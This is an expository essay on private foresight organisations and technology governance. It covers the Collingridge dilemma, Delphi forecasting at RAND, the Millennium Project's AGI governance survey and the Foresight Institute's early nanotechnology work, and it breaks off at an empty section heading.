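# Private foresight organisations and the long-range governance of technology

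## What private foresight organisations are and how they can affect governance

A private foresight organisation is a body outside government that studies possible long-range developments, usually in technology, to influence present decisions. Its studies often begin years or decades before the technology works. In the 1960s, RAND, an American research institute, asked panels of experts about future inventions. The Foresight Institute started in California in 1986 to prepare for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Many of the newer bodies study artificial intelligence (AI), and a few study quantum computing or mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells.

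These organisations hope to affect governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer a technology, and the research behind them. They have no authority to ban an experiment or license a product, so their work affects governance only if someone with power uses it, such as a legislator, a standards committee, a research funder or the scientists themselves. In a 2008 paper on foresight and policy-making, da Costa, Warnke and colleagues list six functions that foresight can serve for a government. It can inform a policy, help officials define one, make it easier to implement, involve more people in making it, or change the policy system so that it copes better with long-term problems. It can also serve a symbolic function by showing the public that policy rests on rational information.

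### Neighbours and borderline cases

Governments do a great deal of foresight themselves. An older UK Parliament briefing put the government's share of funding for British futures work at 75 per cent, though the database it used was biased towards science and technology. Some countries have permanent foresight units. Policy Horizons Canada had more than 40 full-time staff in 2021 and reported to a committee of deputy ministers, the country's highest-ranking civil servants. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures sits in the Prime Minister's Office. Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, attribute the influence of Singapore's units to their closeness to decision makers. They also warn that foresight has to be able to challenge what people in power assume, which requires either some independence or a good deal of trust from senior leaders.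 Officials can't tell a private organisation to drop an awkward subject, but they also don't need to read its work.

A private foresight organisation, in its pure form, starts from a technology that may arrive in ten or thirty years and works back to what somebody should do about it now. Among other similar organisations, a university centre puts scholarship first, a consultancy starts from a client's question, and a campaign group starts from the policy it wants.

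Few organisations fit the definition perfectly, and several of the best-known are borderline. RAND was private in law but got most of its income from military contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of the University of Oxford. Swiss and Geneva authorities set up the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned mainly with AI, campaigns for laws as well as funding research. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are mostly donors and fund more foresight than they produce. Some public bodies are borderline too. Finland's innovation fund, Sitra, is technically under parliament, but it manages its own money and has a mandate to "support and challenge" the government.

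### The Collingridge dilemma

The main reason people give for starting so early is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

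Chlorofluorocarbons show how this can happen. Industry was already using these chemicals on a large scale when researchers found in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, places them among products that everyone thought harmless but that did damage in a way nobody had known about. Scientists then need time to settle the question, and firms that depend on the product have a motive to prolong the argument. However, a foresight panel in 1950 might not have caught the problem.

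The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, nevertheless uses the dilemma in *Emerging technology governance* (2023) to argue for "upstream" governance, which means engaging with a technology while researchers are still developing it. The OECD concedes that predicting a particular technology's path is notoriously difficult or even impossible. It rests its case on the weaker claim that exploring several possible paths gives policy-makers options they would otherwise lack.

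Collingridge's own lesson, according to Genus and Stirling, was that societies should prefer decisions they can reverse cheaply. That meant choosing small units over huge ones, short lead times and low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open at once. Nuclear power and the space shuttle were among his examples of technologies that lacked these features. On that view, a foresight organisation might do more good by arguing for reversible choices than by improving its picture of the future, though it could do both.

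Some technologies have been adequately controlled, contrary to the strict version of the dilemma, which holds that this is impossible. The *UCLA Law Review* article describes several kinds of success. Regulators have coped with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as through engine exhaust. In civil aviation, engineers and operators have built precaution into the equipment and the training. Risky research has also proved fairly controllable, since public agencies pay for much of it and the scientists involved know one another. Scientists paused early work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) in the 1970s while they assessed the danger, although according to the article the safe outcome may have been luck. Diffuse technologies, which group many different capabilities under one name, are much harder to control, and the article's examples include AI and nanotechnology.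 If this is right, mirror life, which is still only a research prospect, should be easier to govern than AI, and a foresight body's success with mirror life would be weak evidence that it could succeed with AI.

### Methods

Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new technologies or risks, is common practice. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, and people usually write several to test a plan against each. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), by the School of International Futures (SOIF), gives the example of the Mont Fleur exercise of 1991–92, in which a cross-party group explored where South Africa might be in ten years and publicised the hopeful scenario in newspapers. A roadmap lists, in order,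 the steps by which a technology might reach a goal. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event, so that later events can count for or against it. Organisers often gather forecasts by the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds.

Few studies have checked how well these methods work. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) reports only one formal evaluation of a horizon scan in its literature sample. Five of the 15 issues identified by that scan became much more important between 2009 and 2019. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many issues the scan left out also became much more important. Japan is an exception. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013) notes that almost 40 years of national Delphi surveys there have allowed forecasts to be compared with events, and that the forecasts were reasonably accurate,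 though more so in some sectors than others.

Accurate foresight does not always influence governments. SOIF points out that many foresight exercises before 2020 identified a pandemic as a key risk, but governments still failed to act on the warning.

### Who pays, and what they get to decide

Genus and Stirling describe two of Collingridge's concerns about expertise and who pays for it: that some interests can afford more experts than others, and that a few experts can come to dominate a field. The second is called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. A young field with a handful of specialists and two or three donors is vulnerable to both problems.

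A funder's influence over an organisation's work depends on the terms of the funding. An endowment is a capital sum whose returns cover an organisation's costs. The donor sets the purpose at the start, and perhaps chooses the first trustees, but after that the organisation can survive the donor's change of mind. General support is money for whatever the organisation does. The staff choose the projects, but the donor decides whether to renew the funding, and staff with a year's cash in the bank will probably keep that in mind.

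A restricted gift gives the donor some influence over the organisation's agenda, because the organisation may spend it only on the purpose the donor names. That influence is smaller if the organisation already planned to do the work, since the gift then frees other money. Under a contract, the client sets the question, the product and the deadline, and sometimes decides who may read the results. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), for example, evaluated a British government programme for the unit that ran it, and was at first confidential. In regranting, the original donor picks a broad field and an intermediary picks the recipients, so a few grant-makers can shape a whole area of research with other people's money.

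An organisation's funding source does not by itself determine whether it is independent. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency is funded through ministry budgets, but it has independent status and carries out research that no ministry requested.

### Evidence of effect

Four questions help explain how any organisation of this kind works. How did it choose the technology it focuses on? Who wrote the agenda and decided which experts, officials and funders to bring together? Who paid, and what could they decide under the terms of the funding? What changed in governance, or in governance research, as a result?

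The question about effects is much the hardest, and a well-documented government case shows why. *Future Flooding*, a study of British flood risk over the next 30 to 100 years, came out in April 2004. Dunleavy and colleagues examined eight projects, conducting about fifty interviews and searching the web for references, and judged this study one of the two most influential. In March 2005 the government published a flood strategy that took up many of the study's findings, including a "portfolio" approach that combines engineering works with softer measures such as financial incentives.

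A law, standard or strategy can repeat a study's wording or ideas without having been influenced by it, because both may draw on the same earlier source. The portfolio idea, for example, was in circulation before *Future Flooding*. Officials said that many of the other issues had been "knocking around" for years, and the researchers had built on data and models from the same ministry that later wrote the strategy. A government may also cite a study for show, which is the symbolic function that da Costa and colleagues describe.

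People who move from a foresight body into government take its ideas with them. The lead researchers of the other leading project, on obesity, did something similar when they helped to chair and guide the panels that oversaw the government's strategy. Such access is valuable, but ministers tend to appoint people they already agree with, so an appointment can result from a policy shift rather than cause it. Access also does not always last. One interviewee complained of building relationships with officials, only for them to have moved to other jobs six months later.

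New research programmes are easier to count. The University of Strathclyde set up a flood defence research group in January 2005, which Dunleavy and colleagues call "impact by association" rather than a direct effect. One interviewee said that an existing research consortium got "a big kick" from *Future Flooding*, but at least three of the consortium's members had been on the study's core team. A growing field will produce foresight studies and research centres at about the same time, even if neither causes the other.

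The main question is what would have happened without the study, and officials' testimony is the closest evidence on it. One official said that the government would have done a less comprehensive job, but "would have eventually got round to it". Another judged the study "30 to 40 per cent significant". Serious floods in 2000 had already alarmed ministers. On this evidence, *Future Flooding* improved the strategy and may have hastened it, but did not bring it about. Gaining a year or two may be a modest benefit for flood defences, but for a technology that changes every few months, it could be most of what a foresight organisation has to offer.

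Testimony can overstate or understate an organisation's influence. A researcher on another project said that the Department for Transport had used the project's scenarios in its business planning, but the evaluators could find nobody there to confirm it. Officials may also remember a borrowed idea as their own. One interviewee thought it "probably a good thing" that the environment ministry had done this, which suggests that influence is hardest to trace when the persuasion is most skilful.

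Broader reviews have found little firm evidence either way. In its 2021 study for the UK's Government Office for Science, SOIF reported a "limited evidence base" on the impact of foresight. Policy-makers could see value in the work, but it was much harder to show that a particular piece of foresight had changed a particular policy, partly because the effects come so much later. The study states that its views are not necessarily the government's, but SOIF's *Developing foresight ecosystems*, a short account of the project, attributes the finding to the Government Office for Science. Cassingena Harper had reached a similar view of innovation policy in 2013, and *Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies*, a review for the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), also found relatively little evidence.

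The available evidence that foresight works can be weak. SOIF illustrates success with Singapore, which has had foresight units for longer than most countries and recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than others did. But Singapore also differs from those countries in size, wealth, politics and much else, so its recovery may have had other causes. These reviews deal largely with public programmes, where an outside evaluator can at least interview the officials who were supposed to use the results. Accounts of a private organisation's influence often come from its staff or donors, who have reason to conclude that it had some.

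## Expert panels at RAND and the Millennium Project

RAND took large philanthropic grants for work on AI in 2023. In the 1960s its main client was the American military, which was planning weapons and policies that would last for decades. RAND then had few ways of looking that far ahead. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) mentions games in which people played the parts of nations, and the practice of asking a single expert or a committee. In committees, the loudest speaker could prevail over better arguments, and people who had stated an opinion in front of colleagues were slow to abandon it.

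RAND's researchers experimented with combining the tips of horse-racing experts, whose forecasts anyone could check within a day. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey, Nicholas Rescher and others later developed the Delphi method and jokingly named it after the Greek oracle. In 2023 the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, used a descendant of the method to ask a panel how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The panel included Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote RAND's best-known Delphi study in 1964.

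### How a Delphi study works

The organisers first choose a panel by looking for people who have published on the subject, asking institutions for names, and asking each expert to suggest others. Gordon warns that experts who recommend one another may form a clique, while the other two methods miss people who have published nothing or whom the institutions don't know. He suggests drawing a grid of candidates and required skills to show which skills are missing. Most panels have 15 to 35 members.

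Each member answers the first questionnaire alone, without knowing who else is taking part. If the question asks for a date, the organisers find the median, or middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. In the next round the members see these figures and may revise their answers. The organisers ask anyone far from the median for a reason, then pass the reasons on without names so that the others can accept or rebut them. A third and fourth round usually follow.

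Suppose that seven experts, A to G, each estimate the year by which a new kind of battery will have an even chance of being on sale.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 | 2040 | 2035–2060 |
| 2 | 2034 | 2037 | 2039 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2075 | 2040 | 2037–2050 |
| 3 | 2036 | 2038 | 2040 | 2041 | 2044 | 2046 | 2075 | 2041 | 2038–2046 |

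After the first round, A points to a working prototype and G replies that the battery needs a metal that is too scarce. E and F move towards the others. They may have found the prototype convincing, or they may have disliked being so far from everyone else, and the organisers can't tell which. By the third round, the range covering the middle half of the estimates has shrunk from 25 years to 8, so the forecast looks much more precise.

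If G was right about the metal and the battery arrives in 2072, the panel's median was 32 years too early in the first round and 31 years too early in the last. The late edge of the middle half of the estimates was 12 years too early in the first round and 26 in the last, so the panel came to agree without learning more. Gordon accepts a version of this point, writing that a Delphi result represents the opinion of one particular group and does not predict what a different panel would say.

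### RAND's forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes the first Delphi study to reach the public. It had a separate panel for each of six subjects: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer chose these subjects somewhat arbitrarily, by their own account. They sent out four questionnaires, about two months apart. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

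The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and asked how likely each was in various periods. From the answers, they worked out the year when each respondent thought the chance reached 50 per cent. Some of the panels' final dates were as follows.

| Forecast | Median | Middle half | Outcome |
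|---|---|---|---|
| Oral contraceptive or other simple, cheap birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Happened, though the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Forecasts improved; the verdict depends on the meaning of "reliable" |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Had not happened by 2000 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Had not happened by 2000 |
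| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Had not happened by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Had not happened by 2000 |

The panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. They predicted a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, which was about a billion too low. They suggested 8 billion for 2100, and Bauman (2020) noted in a short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, that the world had nearly reached that figure 80 years early.

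Gordon's own review, which he calls cursory, lists 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses. This count is too generous. He counts automated translation as a success, but the science panel expected it in the first half of the 1970s, about thirty years before it worked well, and an error that large should count against a forecast of a date. He also doesn't go through every item. The panels also discussed telepathy, anti-gravity and the use of apes for menial work, and gave some of these a median date of "never".

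A full count of forecasts can look much worse than a selection of hits. A review published by Coefficient Giving found that about 45 per cent of 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American futurists of the same period, had come true. Kahn and Wiener had suggested that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. The result shows why a selection of hits is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that panels do badly, because Kahn and Wiener weren't using Delphi.

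On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width, but this did not always make the forecasts more accurate. In the third round, the automation panel's median forecast for when computers would be able to read an IQ test and do well on it was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, after the organisers had clarified the wording, the median was 1990 and the middle half ended at 2000. Language models reached this ability in the 2020s, within the third round's range but outside the fourth's.

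The wording of a question could affect a panel's forecast more than argument did. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the organisers sharpened the question. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. They also admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority views, and that many respondents had answered outside their own field. Membership was also unstable, with between 36 and 53 per cent of participants in each panel answering only one of the four questionnaires.

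One panellist raised a deeper objection, that publishing a forecast may change the event. Gordon and Helmer replied by defining *f*(*x*) as the probability of an event after the organisers have announced that its probability is *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*. For example, announcing a 30 per cent chance of war might frighten governments into cutting the chance to 10 per cent, while announcing 20 per cent might leave it at 20, so 20 per cent is the consistent forecast. This removes the circularity, but a respondent who cares more about peace than about accuracy still has a reason to say 30. Gordon and Helmer conceded that such a person would become partly a "would-be manipulator of the future".

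That temptation is stronger when a panel recommends policies. The war-prevention panel considered 42 proposals and ranked a build-up of the Western bloc's conventional forces as the most desirable, with recognition of Communist China near the bottom. A panel of Soviet experts would almost certainly have ranked them differently, however many rounds it went through.

The study's clearest effect was on research. Gordon credits it, and RAND's general interest in forecasting, with making the field respectable, and thousands of Delphi studies followed. The study sensibly called for preparations against accidental war, mass unemployment from automation, and the misuse of genetic engineering, but these dangers could have been identified without a Delphi panel. It is also hard to credit the study with any later law or treaty on these subjects.

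### Sackman's attack and the replies

Ten years later, RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report funded by the US Air Force that severely criticised the method RAND had invented. The report examined about 150 Delphi studies and found that the method fell short of nearly all professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. Organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert, and experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. Questions were vague, and respondents gave snap judgements on complex matters. Almost nobody checked the results against an independent measure of the truth.

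Sackman also argued that Delphi's celebrated consensus was often a product of group suggestion. *Delphi Critique*, the book version of the report, has a figure on "specious consensus" that refers to a classic psychological effect in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who hear one another's estimates of how far it moved come to agree on a distance. Sackman wanted companies and governments to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it, though he thought it might survive as an informal way of stimulating ideas.

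Some experimental evidence, however, favoured Delphi. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) gave eight groups of about 20 students and graduates a two-round exercise on events in the near future. Delphi did at least as well on these predictions as it had on almanac questions, which ask for facts that the organisers can look up. The spread of answers was also a better guide to accuracy for the predictions than for the facts. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that accuracy increased from round to round wherever it could be checked, and that answers converged mostly between the first and second rounds.

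These results count against the claim that feedback produces only conformity. If some members of a group know more than others, a second round can help spread their knowledge. But the tests used students and questions whose answers were soon available, while Sackman's complaint applies most strongly to forecasts for thirty years ahead, where perhaps nobody on the panel knows much. Later forecasting surveys partly address this problem by including questions whose answers will be known within a few years.

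Another defence of Delphi compares it with the alternatives. Gordon and Helmer argued in 1964 that planners can't avoid relying on expert intuition, and that most objections to Delphi apply with greater force to a casual guess or a meeting. Sackman did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting techniques, and he described his verdict on most existing studies as suggested rather than proven. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, defended long-range forecasts more generally, on the grounds that a forecast is useful if it helps people separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

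Gordon later conceded much of the argument. He held that a Delphi study is valuable for the ideas it generates, including the arguments for extreme positions, and that its results aren't meant to be statistically significant. This is close to the informal use that Sackman accepted. The position is reasonable, but an organisation that adopts it shouldn't present its percentages as the findings of the world's experts.

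### The Millennium Project's study of AGI

According to Anthony's *The Landscape of Foresight Theory and Practice* (2024), the Millennium Project began in 1996 and was for a time part of the World Federation of United Nations Associations. The American futurist Jerome Glenn runs it. It works through "nodes", local groups that connect it with people and institutions in their own countries and recruit participants for its studies.

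Glenn's AGI study had three phases. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) names the Dubai Future Foundation, a government-backed body in the United Arab Emirates, and the Future of Life Institute as funders of the first. The European Commission also contracted Glenn to write a paper on AGI for its research planning. The two funders' money mattered even if they didn't dictate the answers, because it helped put AGI on the agenda of a network that could have studied many other things.

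In the first phase, Glenn's team compiled 22 questions, including how AGI might emerge, whose values it would follow and how people could control it. The project describes the result as the views of 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia. But slides from a planning meeting, The Millennium Project (2023), show that it interviewed only about 25 of them and "documented another 30", apparently from what they had said elsewhere. FFRC (2023), a presentation by the Finland Futures Research Centre, adds that respondents answered only the questions they preferred. The first phase therefore collected useful opinions, but the 55 people did not all answer the same questions.

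The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, a format the Millennium Project had developed. It replaces the rounds with a single online questionnaire, where participants can read other people's comments and change their answers until the deadline. This one ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's later summary, *Future AI* (2026), calls it a survey of 335 people, a figure that includes roughly a hundred who answered no questions.

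Participants rated 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10. The most popular, which 75 per cent rated 9 or 10, was that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. The next two were that an AGI must identify itself as AI and never as a person (74 per cent) and that unauthorised people or machines must not operate or change it (73 per cent). Real-time auditing through software inside every AGI got 29 per cent, and learning from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons came last with 28 per cent. Three-fifths gave top marks to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov had invented them as a plot device and repeatedly showed how they failed.

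Some ideas that were unpopular with the panel still reached the executive summary. Learning from the weapons treaties is its first recommendation for the UN, and real-time auditing is among those for developers. These may well be good ideas, but the panel's ratings can't be why they were included. The report also gives only the final ratings, so readers can't see whether the exchange of comments changed anyone's mind.

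The organisers' framing also shaped the answers. They opened by asking which features a UN agency should have for certifying national licences for AGI, before anyone had said whether such an agency was desirable. When participants rated whole systems of governance, 51 per cent gave high or very high marks for effectiveness to a body of governments, companies and other groups that would use narrower AI systems to help with oversight. A model led by a UN AGI agency got 47 per cent, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owned, nearly the opposite approach, got 45. Putting the most powerful chips in internationally supervised computing centres got 42, and a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI got 41. About 180 people rated each model, so these gaps are too small to show that the panel had a favourite.

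A different panel might have given different answers. The Millennium Project recruited through its nodes and contacts, and its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited anyone studying or working on the subject. *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance real time* extended the call to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. People who believe that AGI is coming and that the world should govern it were surely more likely to respond than people who think the idea is fantasy.

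The published list of participants contains many futurists, academics and consultants. It includes Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, but no participant lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer. Five participants came from LKS, a consultancy in Spain's Basque Country, while only four came from Africa. Of those who stated their gender, 76 per cent were men. A panel with more engineers from the leading laboratories might have given lower marks to requirements that nobody knows how to meet, such as proof of safety before licensing, and more officials from Washington and Beijing might have doubted that their governments would accept a UN inspector. The study covered only non-military AGI, although one participant expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research.

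In the third phase the project wrote five scenarios of how AGI might develop, drawing on the earlier answers.

### The 2025 report and the United Nations

According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the study led the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The Council, an association of former Assembly presidents, can lobby governments, but it has no vote and can't commit the UN to anything.

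Glenn's eight panellists included Russell, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. All served in a personal capacity. The group was much more eminent than the Delphi panel, but it was hand-picked, and Tallinn's institute had helped pay for the study that led to it.

The panel reported in May 2025. It urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider an observatory to watch for AGI, an international certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN AGI agency. The survey questions that Glenn's team wrote in 2023 had included the certification system and the agency, so some of the agenda clearly came from the survey. The panellists might have made these proposals without it, though, since Russell and Bengio had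 been calling for international controls for years.

Three months later the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI, which has since been disputed, and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The timing is weak evidence that Glenn's panel persuaded the Assembly, because governments had already promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024, and an advisory group appointed by the UN Secretary-General had been working on similar proposals since late 2023. Both bodies also deal with AI in general, whereas the main argument of Glenn's report was that AGI needs separate treatment.

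The Delphi study came out in April 2024, before the compact, and one of its 41 items was an independent monitoring system modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This system only loosely resembles the UN's scientific panel, because it would have checked whether AGI developers were obeying their licences. The climate panel was also a common model in debates about AI by then, so diplomats did not need to get the idea from Glenn.

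The proposals specific to the 2025 report are a better test, and they had made little progress. Eight months after the report appeared, Glenn (2026), in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*, was still calling for work to begin.

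## The Foresight Institute and nanotechnology, 1986 to 2009

RAND and the Millennium Project asked panels of experts what was coming, but the founders of the Foresight Institute already had a forecast they believed. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had concluded by the early 1980s that people would one day build machines molecule by molecule, and that these machines would transform the economy, medicine and war. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on the subject, and founded the institute in Palo Alto, California, with Christine Peterson and James Bennett. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, which promoted the settlement of space.

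The institute took its purpose from the book, in which Drexler had argued that society would cope better if "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out" before the breakthroughs caught the public's attention. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) quotes this passage as the reason for its founding. This gave the institute an unusually clear agenda, but also made its standing depend on one person's technical judgement.

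### Drexler's argument for molecular manufacturing

Factories shape matter in lumps that contain vast numbers of atoms. Chemists can make molecules with every atom in a specific place, but these are mostly small, and making them relies on molecules in a liquid bumping into one another at random. Drexler wanted to make large products with the same precision. A tiny mechanical arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that the two bonded only there. Drexler called such a programmable device an "assembler", and later called the whole approach molecular manufacturing.

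Living things were the main evidence that assemblers could work. Cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to build proteins. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, calls this a kind of "existence proof", and compares relying on living cells for manufacturing to making clothes by training spiders and silkworms. Assemblers were supposed to improve on cells as a power loom improves on those animals, by working faster and with more materials. Drexler also argued that small machines would be very productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can move back and forth about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery can process far more material.

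A single assembler would still be useless for making anything large. At a million atoms per second, it would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon. The solution in *Engines of Creation* was for assemblers to build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one made of about a billion atoms, which at that speed could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, the number of assemblers after *t* seconds is

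*N* = 2^(*t*/1000).

After ten hours there would be about 69 billion of them. If they were made of carbon, they would together weigh a tonne after a little over 18 hours, provided the raw materials and energy lasted.

This arithmetic made the technology look both valuable and dangerous. Factories that copy themselves would make goods extremely cheap. A replicator that could use materials found in nature might keep copying itself outside the factory, an accident that became known as "grey goo". The physicist Freeman Dyson had said in a 1972 lecture that self-reproducing machines could end purely economic hardship, or offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the lecture at length.

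Drexler argued that nanotechnology was coming regardless, so the safest course was for the United States and its allies to develop it first rather than stop. The institute therefore spent the next two decades both promoting the technology and warning people about it, and these two jobs sometimes conflicted.

### The 1989 conference

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, announced the institute's first conference on an internet discussion group in July 1989. His announcement, *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (Merkle, 1989), described an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people, mostly scientists and engineers in relevant fields, with some policymakers and industry representatives. The conference took place on 27–29 October. An earthquake ten days earlier had forced organisers to move most sessions from Stanford University to a Palo Alto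 hotel.

The Foresight Institute's programme, *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, lists the chemical company DuPont as a financial supporter, Stanford's computer science department as the host, and the Global Business Network, a consultancy known for its scenarios, as co-sponsor. DuPont scientists gave two of the 17 talks, one of them on designing proteins. Other speakers came from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, Sun Microsystems, Yale, MIT and Japan's RIKEN institute, and covered atomic imaging, molecular electronics, quantum transistors and the limits of computation. According to the institute's retrospective, *1989*, 150 people from three continents attended, and Drexler warned them that the United States had to join in or risk being left behind. Japan's government had already made molecular engineering a priority.

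Five talks on the last afternoon dealt with medical and social consequences. Lester Milbrath, an environmental scholar, asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well. Merkle discussed the risks of self-replicating systems, and the economist Gordon Tullock discussed economic effects. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued for open research over secret research. A panel then discussed which mistakes public policy should avoid. This was a lot of time for a scientific meeting to spend on such subjects, although the listed speakers included no legislators or regulators.

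Participants said the meeting had made them see nanotechnology as legitimate, and Peter Schwartz of the Global Business Network expected people to look back on it as "a seminal event". These comments come from the institute's own newsletter, and Schwartz's firm was a sponsor, so they are weak evidence of what the wider profession thought. The range of speakers is better evidence, because protein chemists and chip designers had few other reasons to share a programme in 1989. MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992.

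### Donors, prizes and critics in the 1990s

The institute's early money came from technology companies and people who had grown rich from them. In 1991 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor paid for two offshoots, including the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which did technical research. Apple was the largest sponsor of a later meeting, and the institute also thanked the instrument maker Beckman, the software firm BIOSYM and a public relations agency in a newsletter. Sponsoring a conference probably gave these firms publicity and contacts but little influence over the institute's views.

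From 1993 the institute also awarded the Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture had suggested that physics allowed people to arrange matter atom by atom. Since 1997 it has awarded two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment, for work that scientists were already doing. To encourage work towards Drexler's goal, it also offered a separate Grand Prize of $250,000 to whoever first built both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale calculating device to set specifications.

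In 1992, well before the US government had a nanotechnology programme, Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was days away from becoming Bill Clinton's running mate. Gore already knew the subject and described molecular nanotechnology as "a brand new approach to fabrication", according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

By November 1998 the conference had about 300 registered participants, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote. *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology*, a trade report, records that Sun and the Ford Motor Company sponsored the conference and that the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, held a forum alongside it. Yet MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes Drexler giving an angry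 lunchtime speech there about the lack of serious research into nanotechnology, to a room full of people who believed they were doing it.

Few of them believed in assemblers. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who pioneered molecular self-assembly (in which molecules arrange themselves into structures), thought enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about making things at this scale. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-like carbon molecules), said that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field" but that Drexler was now "almost a bystander". Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, thought Drexler's circle owed too much to science fiction.

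Merkle replied that self-replicating assemblers were still the most likely route. He said computer scientists were comfortable with the idea because "you can do it on a computer", but chemists would take longer to persuade. This reply partly supports the critics, who doubted that real molecules would behave as tidily as simulated ones. The institute's links to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, also made it easier for mainstream researchers to dismiss both ideas together without working through the physics. Merkle was a director of a cryonics organisation, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board.

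### The Foresight Guidelines

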